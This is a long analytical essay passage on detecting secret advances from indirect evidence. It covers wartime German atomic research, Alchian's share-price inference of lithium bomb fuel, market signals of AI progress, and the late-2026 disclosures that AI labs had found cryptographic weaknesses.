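Wellerstein considers these basic questions, asked so late in the war, perhaps the best evidence that the Germans knew very little. But the Abwehr's interest in 1941, before the Manhattan Project began, complicates the explanation. It had put its questions to a man who passed them straight to the FBI. The Americans also learned from the 1945 questions how far behind the person asking them was.

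General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had used captured German agents to send a message of his own in 1944, according to a passage that his biographer Robert Norris posted under Wellerstein's article. In June, Groves learned that the Americans had arrested several agents who had come through Portugal. His security staff wanted the agents to report that nobody in the United States was working on atomic energy. Groves overruled his staff and had the agents report that certain people at certain universities, none of whom had anything to do with the project, were doing a little work.

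Groves thought the Germans would find a small academic effort more believable than none. A flat denial would have conflicted with anything they already knew, such as the missing papers or the isotope work of 1940, and might have made them more suspicious. A minor university project would have been a harmless explanation for those signs. In Bayesian terms, he was trying to bring the signs' likelihood ratio closer to 1.

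Fermi's absence from the list weakened the story, and Wellerstein observes that a better-coordinated German service would have wondered about it. It is not clear that anyone in Germany believed the story. The following winter the Germans asked which laboratories were working with large quantities of uranium, so at least one person there still suspected more than a minor academic project.

### The signs of a German bomb

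On 2 August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written by Szilard, warning Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. The letter suggested that the reason might be Weizsäcker, who was attached to a research institute in Berlin and whose father was a senior foreign ministry official. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) describes Joachimsthal as the most productive uranium mine in Europe.

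Some German officials were indeed interested in uranium. In April 1939 physicists had told the education ministry about the possible uses of fission, and a small research group had formed. But the group stopped work in August, the month of Einstein's letter, when the army called up several members for training. Germany gave up little by halting uranium exports and could still use the uranium later, so the halt was weak evidence of a large programme. The letter's warning about German interest was correct, because the army began a new uranium project in September.

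Germany had uranium ore, but according to Weapons and Warfare, its industry could not at first turn the ore into oxide and metal on a large scale. Speer later wrote that in the summer of 1943 he released about 1,200 tonnes of uranium for use in ammunition, which a government with a large bomb programme would hardly have done.

Heavy water looked like a more specific sign. Early in 1940, the German chemical company IG Farben tried to buy the entire supply of heavy water held by Norsk Hydro, the Norwegian company with the only working heavy-water plant in Europe. It also wanted about 100 kilograms a month, roughly ten times what the plant was producing. No ordinary industry needed that much. Norsk Hydro refused, and French agents took the supply away, but German troops captured the plant that spring.

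In December 1941, the American chemist Harold Urey brought back a British report that the Germans were using heavy hydrogen from Norway to make heavy paraffin. Arthur Compton, a leading physicist in the American programme, thought the paraffin could only be for a reactor's moderator. He was probably right, but that didn't mean Germany had a large bomb programme. A reactor experiment can use tonnes of heavy water whether its builders want electricity, an engine for ships or plutonium for a bomb. Outsiders could tell from the purchase what kind of research the Germans were doing but not its purpose, just as they can't tell from a purchase of AI chips what the buyer will train.

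The German demand for heavy water came partly from a mistake. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen concluded in a secret report that carbon absorbed too many neutrons to be a good moderator. They were wrong because the carbon they had tested was not pure enough. Columbia's unpublished result on carbon could have corrected the error, so American secrecy may have helped keep the Germans dependent on heavy water. The Allies then took that dependence as a sign of German progress.

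The skill of German physicists worried the Americans at least as much. Many scientists on the Manhattan Project had studied in Germany and knew Heisenberg personally. He had toured the United States in the summer of 1939 and turned down several job offers, and most of his friends concluded that he was going home to serve his country. Hahn had worked on poison gas in the First World War, so they assumed he would help with an atomic bomb too.

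The talent of Germany's physicists gave the Americans good reason to start by assuming that a German bomb was likely, but it didn't show whether Germany was actually building one. A physicist as brilliant as Heisenberg could have spent the war studying cosmic rays instead. Even in 1942, when the German project was at its largest, only about seventy scientists took part, and about forty of them gave it more than half their time. Heisenberg later estimated that Germany spent about 5 million marks on nuclear research and 200 or 300 million on rockets.

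Houghton argues that atomic intelligence analysts tended to judge a country's chances of building a bomb by its general scientific reputation. After the war, the same habit may have led the Americans to make the opposite mistake, underestimating the Soviet Union. They didn't expect a Soviet bomb before 1953, but the first test came in 1949.

Reports from people with contacts in Germany added to the alarm. Peter Debye, a Dutch physicist, had directed the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin until the authorities forced him out. He arrived in America in January 1940 and said that nearly every German expert on atomic physics was visiting his old institute. This was consistent with the army's takeover of the institute. In June 1942, Szilard passed on a false rumour that the Germans had achieved a chain reaction, which they never did during the war. He had heard it from a friend, who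 had heard it from the son of a German physicist.

The Nuclear Museum reports that many scientists thought Germany might be two years ahead. On 22 June 1942, Compton wrote that he did not see how the Americans could catch up unless the Germans had overlooked something or military action delayed them. Less than three weeks earlier, Heisenberg had told Speer that a German bomb would take years.

The Americans had good evidence of German uranium research, but it was weaker evidence of a large bomb programme than it seemed. The demand for heavy water and the visits to Debye's institute came from the same modest army project. To an analyst who knew about that project, neither sign was much evidence that Germany also had a larger one to build a bomb.

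### Lecture lists and a man in Berlin

Rudolf Peierls knew from his work with Frisch that a bomb was possible, and as a German-born physicist he knew many of the people who might be building one. Klaus Fuchs, a younger German refugee, joined him at the University of Birmingham in May 1941, according to Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*. The two men helped British intelligence by looking through German scientific journals to find out where physicists were working and what they were publishing.

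The journal *Physikalische Zeitschrift* listed the physics courses that German universities were offering each term, along with the lecturers' names. Peierls reasoned that a large bomb programme would take many of the best physicists away from their normal teaching. He and Fuchs found that most were still in their usual places and teaching their usual subjects. This suggested that Germany had no crash programme, or at least none that had drawn in much of the profession.

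They did this work in the early 1940s, while American scientists were still close to panic. British intelligence took longer to reach a firm conclusion, but by the winter of 1943–44 it judged that Germany was not doing large-scale work on a bomb. It based that judgement only partly on the lecture lists.

The Manhattan Project took many physicists away from their universities, and a German programme of that size would have changed the lists. German scientists could, however, do small-scale uranium research and still give their lectures. The lists could therefore count against a large programme but could not rule out a small one. The method also depended on the lists being accurate. A professor might be listed while an assistant gave the lectures, or a government might print false lists to deceive foreign readers. But faking the normal activity of an entire profession for several years would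 have been difficult.

The British also had inside sources. The best known was Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian who worked in scientific publishing in Berlin and secretly passed information to British intelligence. His work gave him an excuse to talk to scientists, and he knew Hahn and other members of the uranium project. Someone in his position could learn what the physicists were trying to do and how well it was going, which lecture lists would not show. His biographer, Arnold Kramish, credits him with important reports on the German project, but British intelligence has kept its files on him closed, so it is hard to say how much he contributed to the British conclusion or when.

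Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born American physicist who investigated the German project, wrote that in February 1945 Rosbaud asked Gerlach whether he had considered that Allied scientists might know as much as he did, or more. Gerlach still thought that German work on heavy water would be valuable to the Allies. Wellerstein wonders whether Gerlach then tried to find out what they knew, prompting the questions that reached the FBI. This is unlikely, because Hoover reported those questions on 9 February, which leaves little time for a conversation that month to have prompted them.

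While Fuchs was helping the British study Germany from the outside, he became an inside source himself, giving the Soviet Union secrets from the British bomb project.

### Why the Americans waited for documents

Groves, who took over American atomic intelligence in the summer of 1943, assumed that Germany was making a full effort to build a bomb unless he had positive knowledge that it wasn't. The British evidence made a large programme less likely, but most of it was the absence of signs the British had looked for. Groves was building enormous secret factories himself, so he knew that a government could hide a great deal.

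An example with invented numbers shows why he could accept the British evidence and still keep looking. Suppose the Americans put the chance of a large German programme at 50%, and that the lecture lists would look normal in 80% of countries without such a programme and in 10% of countries with one. Normal lists would then reduce the probability to about 11%. Further precautions would still be worthwhile if missing a German bomb would do more than eight times as much harm as preparing for one that didn't exist. Most people in Washington would have put the ratio much higher.

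Groves relied on the Alsos mission to settle the matter. This team of soldiers and scientists followed the Allied armies across Europe, first through Italy and then into France and Belgium, where it found some of the uranium ore the Germans had captured. According to Big Think, documents from Rennes in France and Eindhoven in the Netherlands pointed to Strasbourg as a centre of atomic research. French troops took the city in November 1944, and Colonel Boris Pash, the commander of Alsos, found several German physicists there disguised as medical staff.

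Goudsmit, the scientific head of the mission, searched the papers Weizsäcker had left behind. They showed that German work was still at the laboratory stage and had not yet produced a working reactor. Houghton concludes that this evidence made a German bomb before the end of the war seem highly unlikely. The documents were much more persuasive than the lecture lists because German scientists had written them for one another and described the research directly.

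Leads from Paris and Strasbourg helped Alsos identify a plant at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, that was producing uranium metal. At Groves's recommendation, 612 American bombers attacked the plant on 15 March 1945. By then he was less worried about a German bomb than about the Soviet army, which would reach Oranienburg first. In April, Alsos captured a small, unfinished reactor in Haigerloch and rounded up most of the scientists whom the British later held at Farm Hall.

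The American project continued after Strasbourg, although fear of a German bomb had been one of the main reasons for starting it. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat had joined the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos because he feared Germany would build a bomb first. Coldspur reports that he asked to leave when it seemed that the Germans would fail, and that he may also have objected to hearing Groves describe the Soviet Union as the next enemy. He left on Christmas Eve 1944.

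## Share prices and the fuel of the hydrogen bomb, 1953–1954

In the early 1950s the American public knew that the United States was developing a hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to fuse light atomic nuclei. The design, including the fuel, was secret. The first test, in November 1952, used liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that had to be kept extremely cold. The Castle Bravo test, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, used lithium deuteride, a more practical fuel that is solid at room temperature. By his own account, the economist Armen Alchian had already worked out from share prices that the new bomb needed lithium.

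### Alchian's memorandum

Alchian worked at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. He and his fellow economists wanted to know which metal the bomb needed, but RAND's physicists and engineers would not tell them. *The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014) quotes an interview in which Alchian described how he found out. The candidates were lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium. He spent about ten minutes looking up their producers in a government yearbook, then asked a stockbroker for the companies' share prices. Shares in Lithium Corporation of America had risen sharply, while the others had hardly moved.

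Alchian circulated a memorandum, "The Stock Market Speaks", within RAND. The head of RAND soon told him to suppress it. Newhard writes that the paper was confiscated and destroyed, but Alchian recalled only that he withdrew it and put it away. Nobody has found a copy, so the story depends on what Alchian remembered more than forty years later.

His conclusion was correct, and the only known response was to suppress it. It is unclear how much the memorandum could have helped the Soviet Union, which had tested its own lithium deuteride bomb in August 1953. At most, Soviet readers would have learned that the Americans had chosen the same fuel.

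### How an event study works

Economists now call this kind of exercise an event study. A share may rise only because the whole market is rising, so the analyst first estimates what the share would normally have done and then subtracts that from what it did:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's average return when the market does not move, and β measures how strongly the share follows the market. The analyst estimates both from an earlier period in which nothing unusual seems to have happened.

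Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2. In a week when the market rises by 2%, the share should rise by 2.4%. If it rises by 9.4% instead, the abnormal return is 7%. How surprising that is depends on how much the share's returns usually vary. If its weekly abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 4.5% in the earlier period, 7% is about 1.6 standard deviations, and chance could easily explain it. Economists usually look for about two standard deviations or more, which chance alone produces roughly one time in twenty.

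A run of good weeks is stronger evidence than a single good week. If the abnormal returns over four weeks add up to 20%, the analyst compares this with the weekly standard deviation of 4.5% multiplied by the square root of four, or 9%. The four-week return is then about 2.2 standard deviations, so chance is a less likely explanation.

Alchian compared the prices by eye. Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, tested Alchian's conclusion formally. He took January to July 1953 as the normal period and looked for abnormal returns from August to December. In the simplest version, which measures returns against the share's own average instead of the market's, Lithium Corporation's total abnormal return was statistically significant from mid-November to mid-December, apart from a dip at the end of November.

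This result is fairly fragile. If the normal period ends in June instead of July, the weekly result is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. When Struby adjusted for the market, only one weekly return remained significant, although daily returns were still significant for much of late November and early December.

The result changes more if the normal period also includes April to December 1954. The abnormal returns then generally become significant only at the end of March 1954, after the test. But Lithium Corporation's shares gained an average of 2.75% a week in those later months, a rate that would quadruple the price in a year. Treating such gains as normal makes it harder to detect anything unusual in 1953. The original normal period therefore seems the better choice, though seven months of prices for a small, thinly traded company are limited evidence.

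Alchian was also comparing four companies. If their shares moved independently, the chance that at least one would pass a 5% significance test by luck was nearly one in five, and higher if he checked many different weeks. A significant result for Lithium Corporation is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if he had suspected lithium from the start.

### When the price rose

Alchian's memories do not fit the prices that Newhard collected from *The Wall Street Journal*. In an essay published in 1996, Alchian recalled that the shares rose from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, and that he wrote the memorandum in January. In the later interview he remembered a rise from $2 to about $10, and thought he had noticed it around October. Newhard found these prices for Lithium Corporation:

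| Date | Share price |
|---|---|
| 2 January 1953 | $5.25 |
| Mid-September 1953 | $3.50 |
| 31 December 1953 | $5.125 |
| 26 February 1954, the last trading day before Castle Bravo | $8.875 |
| 23 March 1954 | $13.125 |
| 31 March 1954 | $11.375 |
| 30 December 1954 | $28.75 |

The shares reached $13 only in late March 1954, after the test. They rose 46% between the September low and the end of 1953, but that only brought them back to about their January 1953 level. Newhard therefore dates the rise from January 1954, while Struby dates it from the autumn. The price rose 34% in November, fell 13% in December and rose 49% in January, so either date is defensible.

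Alchian also remembered that the price stabilised after the test, but it more than tripled by the end of the year. He probably mixed up prices from before and after Castle Bravo. If he wrote in January, he correctly identified the fuel before the test, but from a much smaller rise than he later described. If he wrote in late March, the rise was far more striking, but by then he could have read about lithium in the newspapers.

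### Leaks, guesses and ordinary business

Newhard's most impressive figures come from after the test. Lithium Corporation's shares rose 48% within about three weeks of Castle Bravo and ended March up 28%, while the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, rose only 2 or 3%. Over all of 1954, Lithium Corporation's shares gained 461%, while those of the three other companies Newhard tracked gained 61% to 64%.

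Less than a sixth of the share price's dollar rise that year came before the test, and much of the rest followed public news. The price barely moved in the first few days after the test, when the government had announced only an "atomic device". On 14 March *The New York Times* reported that the device was a hydrogen bomb, and the shares rose from $10.75 on 15 March to $13.125 on 23 March. Investors seem to have learned about the explosion from the newspapers.

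The rise in the autumn of 1953 more likely reflected secret information. According to a history published by Y-12, the plant in Tennessee that separated lithium isotopes for the bomb, the Soviet test in August surprised the United States. Officials from the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, hurried to the plant to ask how it could produce more lithium-6, the isotope they wanted. In September workers began a rushed fifteen-month project to install a new process in two large buildings. Lithium Corporation's shares reached their lowest price that month and then began to recover.

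Suppliers could have noticed the new demand and bought shares, or told friends who then bought them. Newhard points out that American federal courts did not rule against trading on inside information until 1966. But there is no record of who bought the shares or why.

The company was also doing well in ways not obviously connected to bombs. On 30 November *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it had earned 26 cents a share in the first nine months of 1953, up from 3 cents a year earlier. The abnormal returns began somewhat before this report, and Struby suggests that some buyers may have known about the earnings in advance. In 1954 about two thirds of American lithium went into greases and ceramics, and producers were expanding to meet demand. But some of the earnings may have come from government orders, in which case an investor could have profited from the bomb programme without knowing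 it existed.

People had also been guessing publicly about lithium for years. In February 1950, TIME's *A Touch of Sun* called lithium a probable ingredient and said lithium hydride would be "handy". *Popular Science* called it "the H Bomb metal" in 1952, though it described the use of lithium inside the bomb itself as pure speculation. These articles alone cannot easily explain the timing, because anyone they persuaded could have bought the shares long before the autumn of 1953. News of the Soviet test may have made the old guesses seem more plausible.

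On 28 January 1954, *The Wall Street Journal* described lithium as the key to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb and named Lithium Corporation among the producers. Struby writes that the press had not yet identified lithium at the end of March, but the Journal had done so two months earlier. If Alchian circulated his memorandum in January, he was at most a few weeks ahead of the newspaper.

The government still treated the fuel as secret. When fallout from Castle Bravo landed on a Japanese fishing boat, American officials offered specialists to treat the crew but would not reveal what the fallout contained, because they feared the Soviets would learn about the lithium. By April, TIME's *The Making of the H-Bomb* had named lithium-6 deuteride as the likely fuel.

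Investors probably combined some private information with good commercial news and public guesses, and nobody can now say how much each contributed. Alchian did not need to separate them to pick the right metal, but a government using his method would want to know whether it could learn anything from share prices that it could not learn from newspapers. In this case, share prices may have provided such information for a few months at most.

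### Why the method worked

Alchian already knew that the programme existed, and he had only four metals to choose from. Suppose he thought them equally likely, and that a rise like Lithium Corporation's was five times as probable if lithium was the fuel as if it was not. The probability that the fuel was lithium would then increase from 25% to about 63%. Evidence of the same strength would raise a 2% chance that a laboratory has a secret breakthrough to only about 9%.

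He was also lucky that one small company depended so heavily on which fuel the bomb used. Lithium Corporation had sales of about $2.3 million in 1953, so government orders could make a large difference to its profits. Newhard left out Westinghouse, which produced thorium, because it was too large and diversified for one metal to affect its share price much. Newhard also left out Foote Mineral, another lithium producer, which would have been a useful check because investors who expected the bomb to use lithium had reason to buy its shares too.

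At best, the share price showed which fuel the scientists at Los Alamos had chosen, not whether the bomb would work. Even they were unsure of that. As late as October 1953 they considered cancelling a test of cheaper, unenriched lithium, and Castle Bravo exploded with about two and a half times the expected force.

### Looking for the same signs in AI

Financial markets seem to respond to AI progress. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied yields on US government bonds, meaning the annual return from holding a bond until it matures. A July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Long-term yields fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

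Andrews and Farboodi compared these falls with changes around 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates. Within fifteen trading days on either side of a release, a fall this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after correcting for testing many bonds at once. A second method gave 8%, and neither method gave a significant result over thirty days on either side. The falls were larger around the 17 releases when users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved their predictions for general AI closer, which makes it more likely that the falls were related to AI.

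It is much harder to say what investors believed. In the standard theory, people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so interest rates should rise. The same applies if they fear that AI will kill everyone. Andrews and Farboodi found the opposite. Investors may have lowered their estimates of growth or of an extreme outcome, but there are other explanations. AI might, for example, shift wealth towards rich households that save more, or improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. An analyst looking for signs of a secret breakthrough would therefore not know whether to watch for a rise or a fall in yields.

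Yields usually began to fall ten to fifteen trading days before a release, which might mean that some investors had early information. The advance access that outside testers sometimes get would not explain a fall that early, because METR, which evaluates AI models, received GPT-4.5 only seven days before its release. Employees could have talked, or investors could have reacted to rumours and other public news.

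Andrews and Farboodi also knew the release dates and could average over 30 of them. A government looking for a hidden model has no release date to work from, and long-term yields often move by a tenth of a percentage point for reasons unrelated to AI. The study covers models that companies were about to announce, and the fall in Bitcoin's price in December 2026 followed public statements about AI and cryptography. Neither shows that markets can detect a model that a company intends to keep secret.

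Share prices are not obviously more useful. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern around model releases, either in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, or in the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia. Nvidia supplies several AI developers, so a rise in its share price would not show which of them had made progress. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no publicly traded shares during the period of the study. Google's parent company did, but it earns money from so many other things that one unreleased model might barely affect its share price.

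The closest equivalent to Lithium Corporation would be a small listed company that makes a component needed for only one approach to AI. Newhard suggests watching foreign stock exchanges for secret government work that affects the profits of listed companies, and doing so might reveal a sudden order for such a component. But a developer that finds a better training method and runs it on chips it already owns need not buy anything new.

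## Secret advances in cryptography, from the 1970s to December 2026

A new way to make or break a code may require only a mathematician's idea, leaving outsiders no factory to photograph and no orders for unusual metal to trace. They often have to rely on the advice governments give to others. Cryptography is therefore a close historical parallel to the case of an AI developer that improves its methods without buying new chips.

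### Two secrets that lasted for decades

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued that this might not be necessary. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another soon afterwards. They had discovered public-key cryptography, in which anyone can lock a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can unlock it.

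GCHQ kept its discovery of public-key cryptography secret until December 1997. The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same idea in 1976. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented RSA, a system very similar to the one Clifford Cocks had devised at GCHQ, and much of the internet later depended on it.

Outsiders had almost no way to detect GCHQ's discovery. Flerov could notice that papers were missing because American physicists had been publishing them, but GCHQ's mathematicians had never published their secret work. The agency also made little use of the discovery, so there was no new kind of equipment in service for outsiders to see. For an analyst in 1975, finding no sign of a British breakthrough was therefore not evidence that there hadn't been one.

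The Data Encryption Standard (DES) gave outsiders more to examine. IBM designed this cipher in the early 1970s, and the US government adopted it in 1977 for unclassified data. DES scrambles a message partly by looking up small pieces of it in fixed tables. IBM published the tables but did not explain how it had chosen the numbers. Critics knew the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had advised on the design. Some suspected the tables contained a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read people's messages.

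In 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published differential cryptanalysis, a general method of attacking ciphers by comparing how they scramble pairs of similar messages. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) resisted it surprisingly well, and most other substitution tables would have made the cipher weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, disclosed that the team had known about the method by 1974 and had chosen the tables to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons secret because they would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

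The critics were right that the designers were withholding something, but wrong to suspect that the tables weakened the cipher. The tables strengthened it against an attack that IBM and the NSA were keeping secret. Unexplained numbers look the same whether they weaken a cipher or strengthen it, so the critics could have told the difference only by testing the tables against that attack.

Critics of DES had a better case when they complained that its key was too short, because they could calculate for themselves how long a computer would need to try every key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a DES key in less than three days.

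### The NSA's announcement of August 2015

In August 2015 the NSA announced that it would move to quantum-resistant algorithms, also called post-quantum cryptography. For about a decade it had encouraged its suppliers to adopt elliptic-curve cryptography, a form of public-key cryptography that uses shorter keys than RSA. A large enough quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic curves, but nobody was known to be close to building one. The NSA told suppliers that had not yet adopted elliptic curves not to spend much on doing so, and to prepare for the new algorithms instead.

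*Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) points out that the NSA dropped the smaller elliptic curves from its approved list but brought back RSA, which it had been treating as outdated. The NSA also required a higher level of security from elliptic curves than from RSA. This leniency toward RSA is hard to explain if the NSA was worried only about quantum computers.

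Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes discussed the rival explanations in an article called "A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma". They could not settle the question from public evidence. The main explanations would have left different traces:

| Why the NSA might have acted | Evidence that would have supported it | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
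| It expected a powerful quantum computer sooner than the public did | Urgent advice to abandon RSA too | It accepted RSA for the time being |
| It could attack elliptic curves with ordinary computers | A rush to remove them from its own networks | It dropped the smaller curves but kept a larger one for top-secret data |
| It could break the new algorithms and wanted others to use them | Exemptions for American secrets | It later required the new algorithms for American secrets |
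| It wanted to save suppliers from paying for two changes | Advice aimed at suppliers that had not yet changed | Its advice was aimed at those suppliers |
| It wanted to distance itself from elliptic curves for political reasons | Internal records | Very little |

The political explanation is that the NSA might have wanted to move on from elliptic curves because they reminded people of the weakness it was suspected of planting in a standard based on them. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 had strengthened that suspicion.

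The wish to spare suppliers a second change fits the advice best and requires no secret discovery. The NSA also said that some older systems would stay in use longer than planned, which is a reasonable explanation for the return of RSA. Neither explanation rules out a limited attack on the smaller curves. The third explanation has become much less plausible. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new American national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. The NSA would hardly require these algorithms if it thought rivals might find the same weakness in them.

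Official advice is hard to interpret because an agency may know a secret and still base its recommendations on ordinary concerns such as deadlines, budgets and old equipment. An unexplained change in advice is some evidence of a secret, but the 2015 change had too many possible explanations to be strong evidence.

### Rumours, 25 November to 1 December 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI laboratories had solved a series of famous mathematical problems, and people began to wonder whether the laboratories had also found ways to break codes. On 25 November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that the laboratories were almost certainly withholding "one or more bombshells" and predicted that some of their algorithms would break systems already in use (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*).

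Aaronson had not seen the work. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) notes that he trusted rumours he had heard, so his readers were getting second-hand information from inside sources as well as his own reasoning. Two days later he added that the one breakthrough he had specific information about would not imminently endanger any system in use. Many people repeated his original statement without this qualification.

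Cook's *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (28 November 2026) made an argument much like Flerov's. Mathematicians had recently published AI-assisted proofs in many areas, but cryptography was conspicuously missing. The laboratories were still publishing freely on neighbouring subjects, which made the gap stronger evidence of secrecy.

Cook also gave a reason for doubt. A proof of something mathematicians already believe, such as the Riemann hypothesis, does not break any code. An attack requires a new idea, and Cook thought that coming up with one might be harder for AI than settling a known conjecture. If so, cryptography could have been missing because the laboratories had found nothing. Cook rightly treated the gap as evidence of a secret but not proof, and within a week it emerged that there was one.

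The rumours about what the laboratories had found were less accurate. Some people claimed that AI had broken RSA-2048, a widely used version of RSA. Others thought that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a famous problem about which calculations computers can do quickly. On 29 November, the site America 2.0 rated the evidence that RSA had been broken as "low". This was sensible, but the site would raise its rating only for published work or official statements, so it would have missed a well-kept secret.

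That weekend, 21 cryptographers launched the Cryptography Incident Review Group to advise on disclosing discoveries of this kind. An Anthropic engineer set off more speculation by sharing a link to a statement the group had not yet published. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that on Monday 30 November, Germany's cybersecurity agency said its experts were intensively reviewing claims that someone had broken RSA-2048.

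Another clue came from Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said Anthropic had briefed him on a paper. On Sunday he posted a code computed from the paper's title, which would let him prove later that he had known about it. By early Monday someone had worked out the title.

Anthropic published the research that evening. Its unreleased models had found a theoretical way for quantum computers to attack lattice problems, the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. For key sizes used in practice, the attack was much slower than existing methods. The review group saw no short-term danger. An outsider could reasonably have concluded on Monday night that this research was the secret behind the rumours.

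### Wednesday 2 December

By early afternoon in Washington, the NSA had published a new advisory telling the owners, operators and suppliers of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography (NSA, 2026). The advisory said AI companies had told the government about new findings that affected some cryptography already in use, but it did not name the companies or the systems.

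The NSA told readers that a discovery existed, whereas in 2015 they had to infer one. The warning was also a clear change from earlier advice, as another NSA release that autumn (NSA, 2026) had attributed the threat to quantum computing. Cryptography researcher Edoardo Persichetti called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" in an interview for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

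The NSA described a "significant threat" in its own release. The same day, it issued the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* with the White House cyber office (ONCD) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The joint statement found no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. They are compatible if the danger is some way off, because a spy can store encrypted messages now and read them years later, and military equipment can stay in use for decades. But the agencies did not explain this clearly, and many readers had to guess which statement to believe.

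Some observers, including Otto that afternoon, connected the warning to Anthropic's lattice papers. The NSA's advice was already good evidence against this. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noted that the agency had referred to several companies and left the lattice-based standards unchanged. It would have been strange for the NSA to urge everyone to adopt those standards quickly if it had been worried about lattices.

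Cryptographers then tried to work out which systems the discoveries affected. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) looked at which older algorithms the NSA wanted operators to find and which it would still accept as a stopgap. He concluded that the smaller elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, read the same list and was less confident. The NSA's earlier guidance already preferred the same algorithms, so the agency would probably have repeated them with or without a new attack. Valsorda may still have been right, but Hurst was right that the list was weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. They agreed that operators should switch quickly, so most readers did not need to know which of them was correct.

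Late that evening, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly supported the government's advice. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post in which Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that officials or companies had briefed Cloudflare on "something" and called it a big deal. He told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) reports that he later retreated from this and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines.

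Prince's first post shows a common difficulty with inside sources. He knew more than his readers, but he could not tell them which parts of his advice came from the briefing and which were ordinary caution.

### Thursday 3 and Friday 4 December

On Thursday Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), settled the argument about lattices by telling journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned other algorithms in current use. He said it was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's research, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption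 threat* (The News International, 2026) reports that the prime minister's office also agreed with the American assessment.

The NCSC had learned about the discovery from the United States through classified channels, so Whitehouse was confirming what an ally had told his agency, not reporting an independent detection. His statement was still much better evidence than the rumours, because the NCSC has its own cryptographers and he was willing to call the discovery valid in public.

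Google and Mozilla, which make the Chrome and Firefox browsers, announced the same day that they would move away from one of the smaller elliptic curves, which fitted Valsorda's reading. The announcements would be strong evidence for it if the companies had acted on private briefings, but would add very little if they were only being careful after reading the NSA's advisory, because they would not be independent evidence. Google had signed the joint statement on Wednesday, but neither company's decision showed how much the company knew.

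Many experts urged calm and said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, according to *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026). They were right about the public evidence, but the NSA had already acknowledged discoveries that it would not describe.

On Friday the investor Martin Shkreli falsely claimed there was a proof that ordinary computers could do anything quantum computers can do. Mark Chen of OpenAI flatly denied it. A denial like this helps calm people, but if a company denies every false rumour, outsiders will start to believe the ones it refuses to discuss.

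### Saturday 5 December

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the NSA had been referring to their work. While testing unreleased models in recent months, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses did not affect the federal post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the lattice papers and posed no immediate threat to the public.

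The White House shared the statement. A US official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay that "Bank accounts are not being drained" and that people did not need to hoard food (*The world is not ending*, 2026).

The companies did not name the affected algorithms. They are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how long the secret lasted or whether the rumours that began in October referred to the same findings. They also do not know how expensive an attack would be or how much better it might become.

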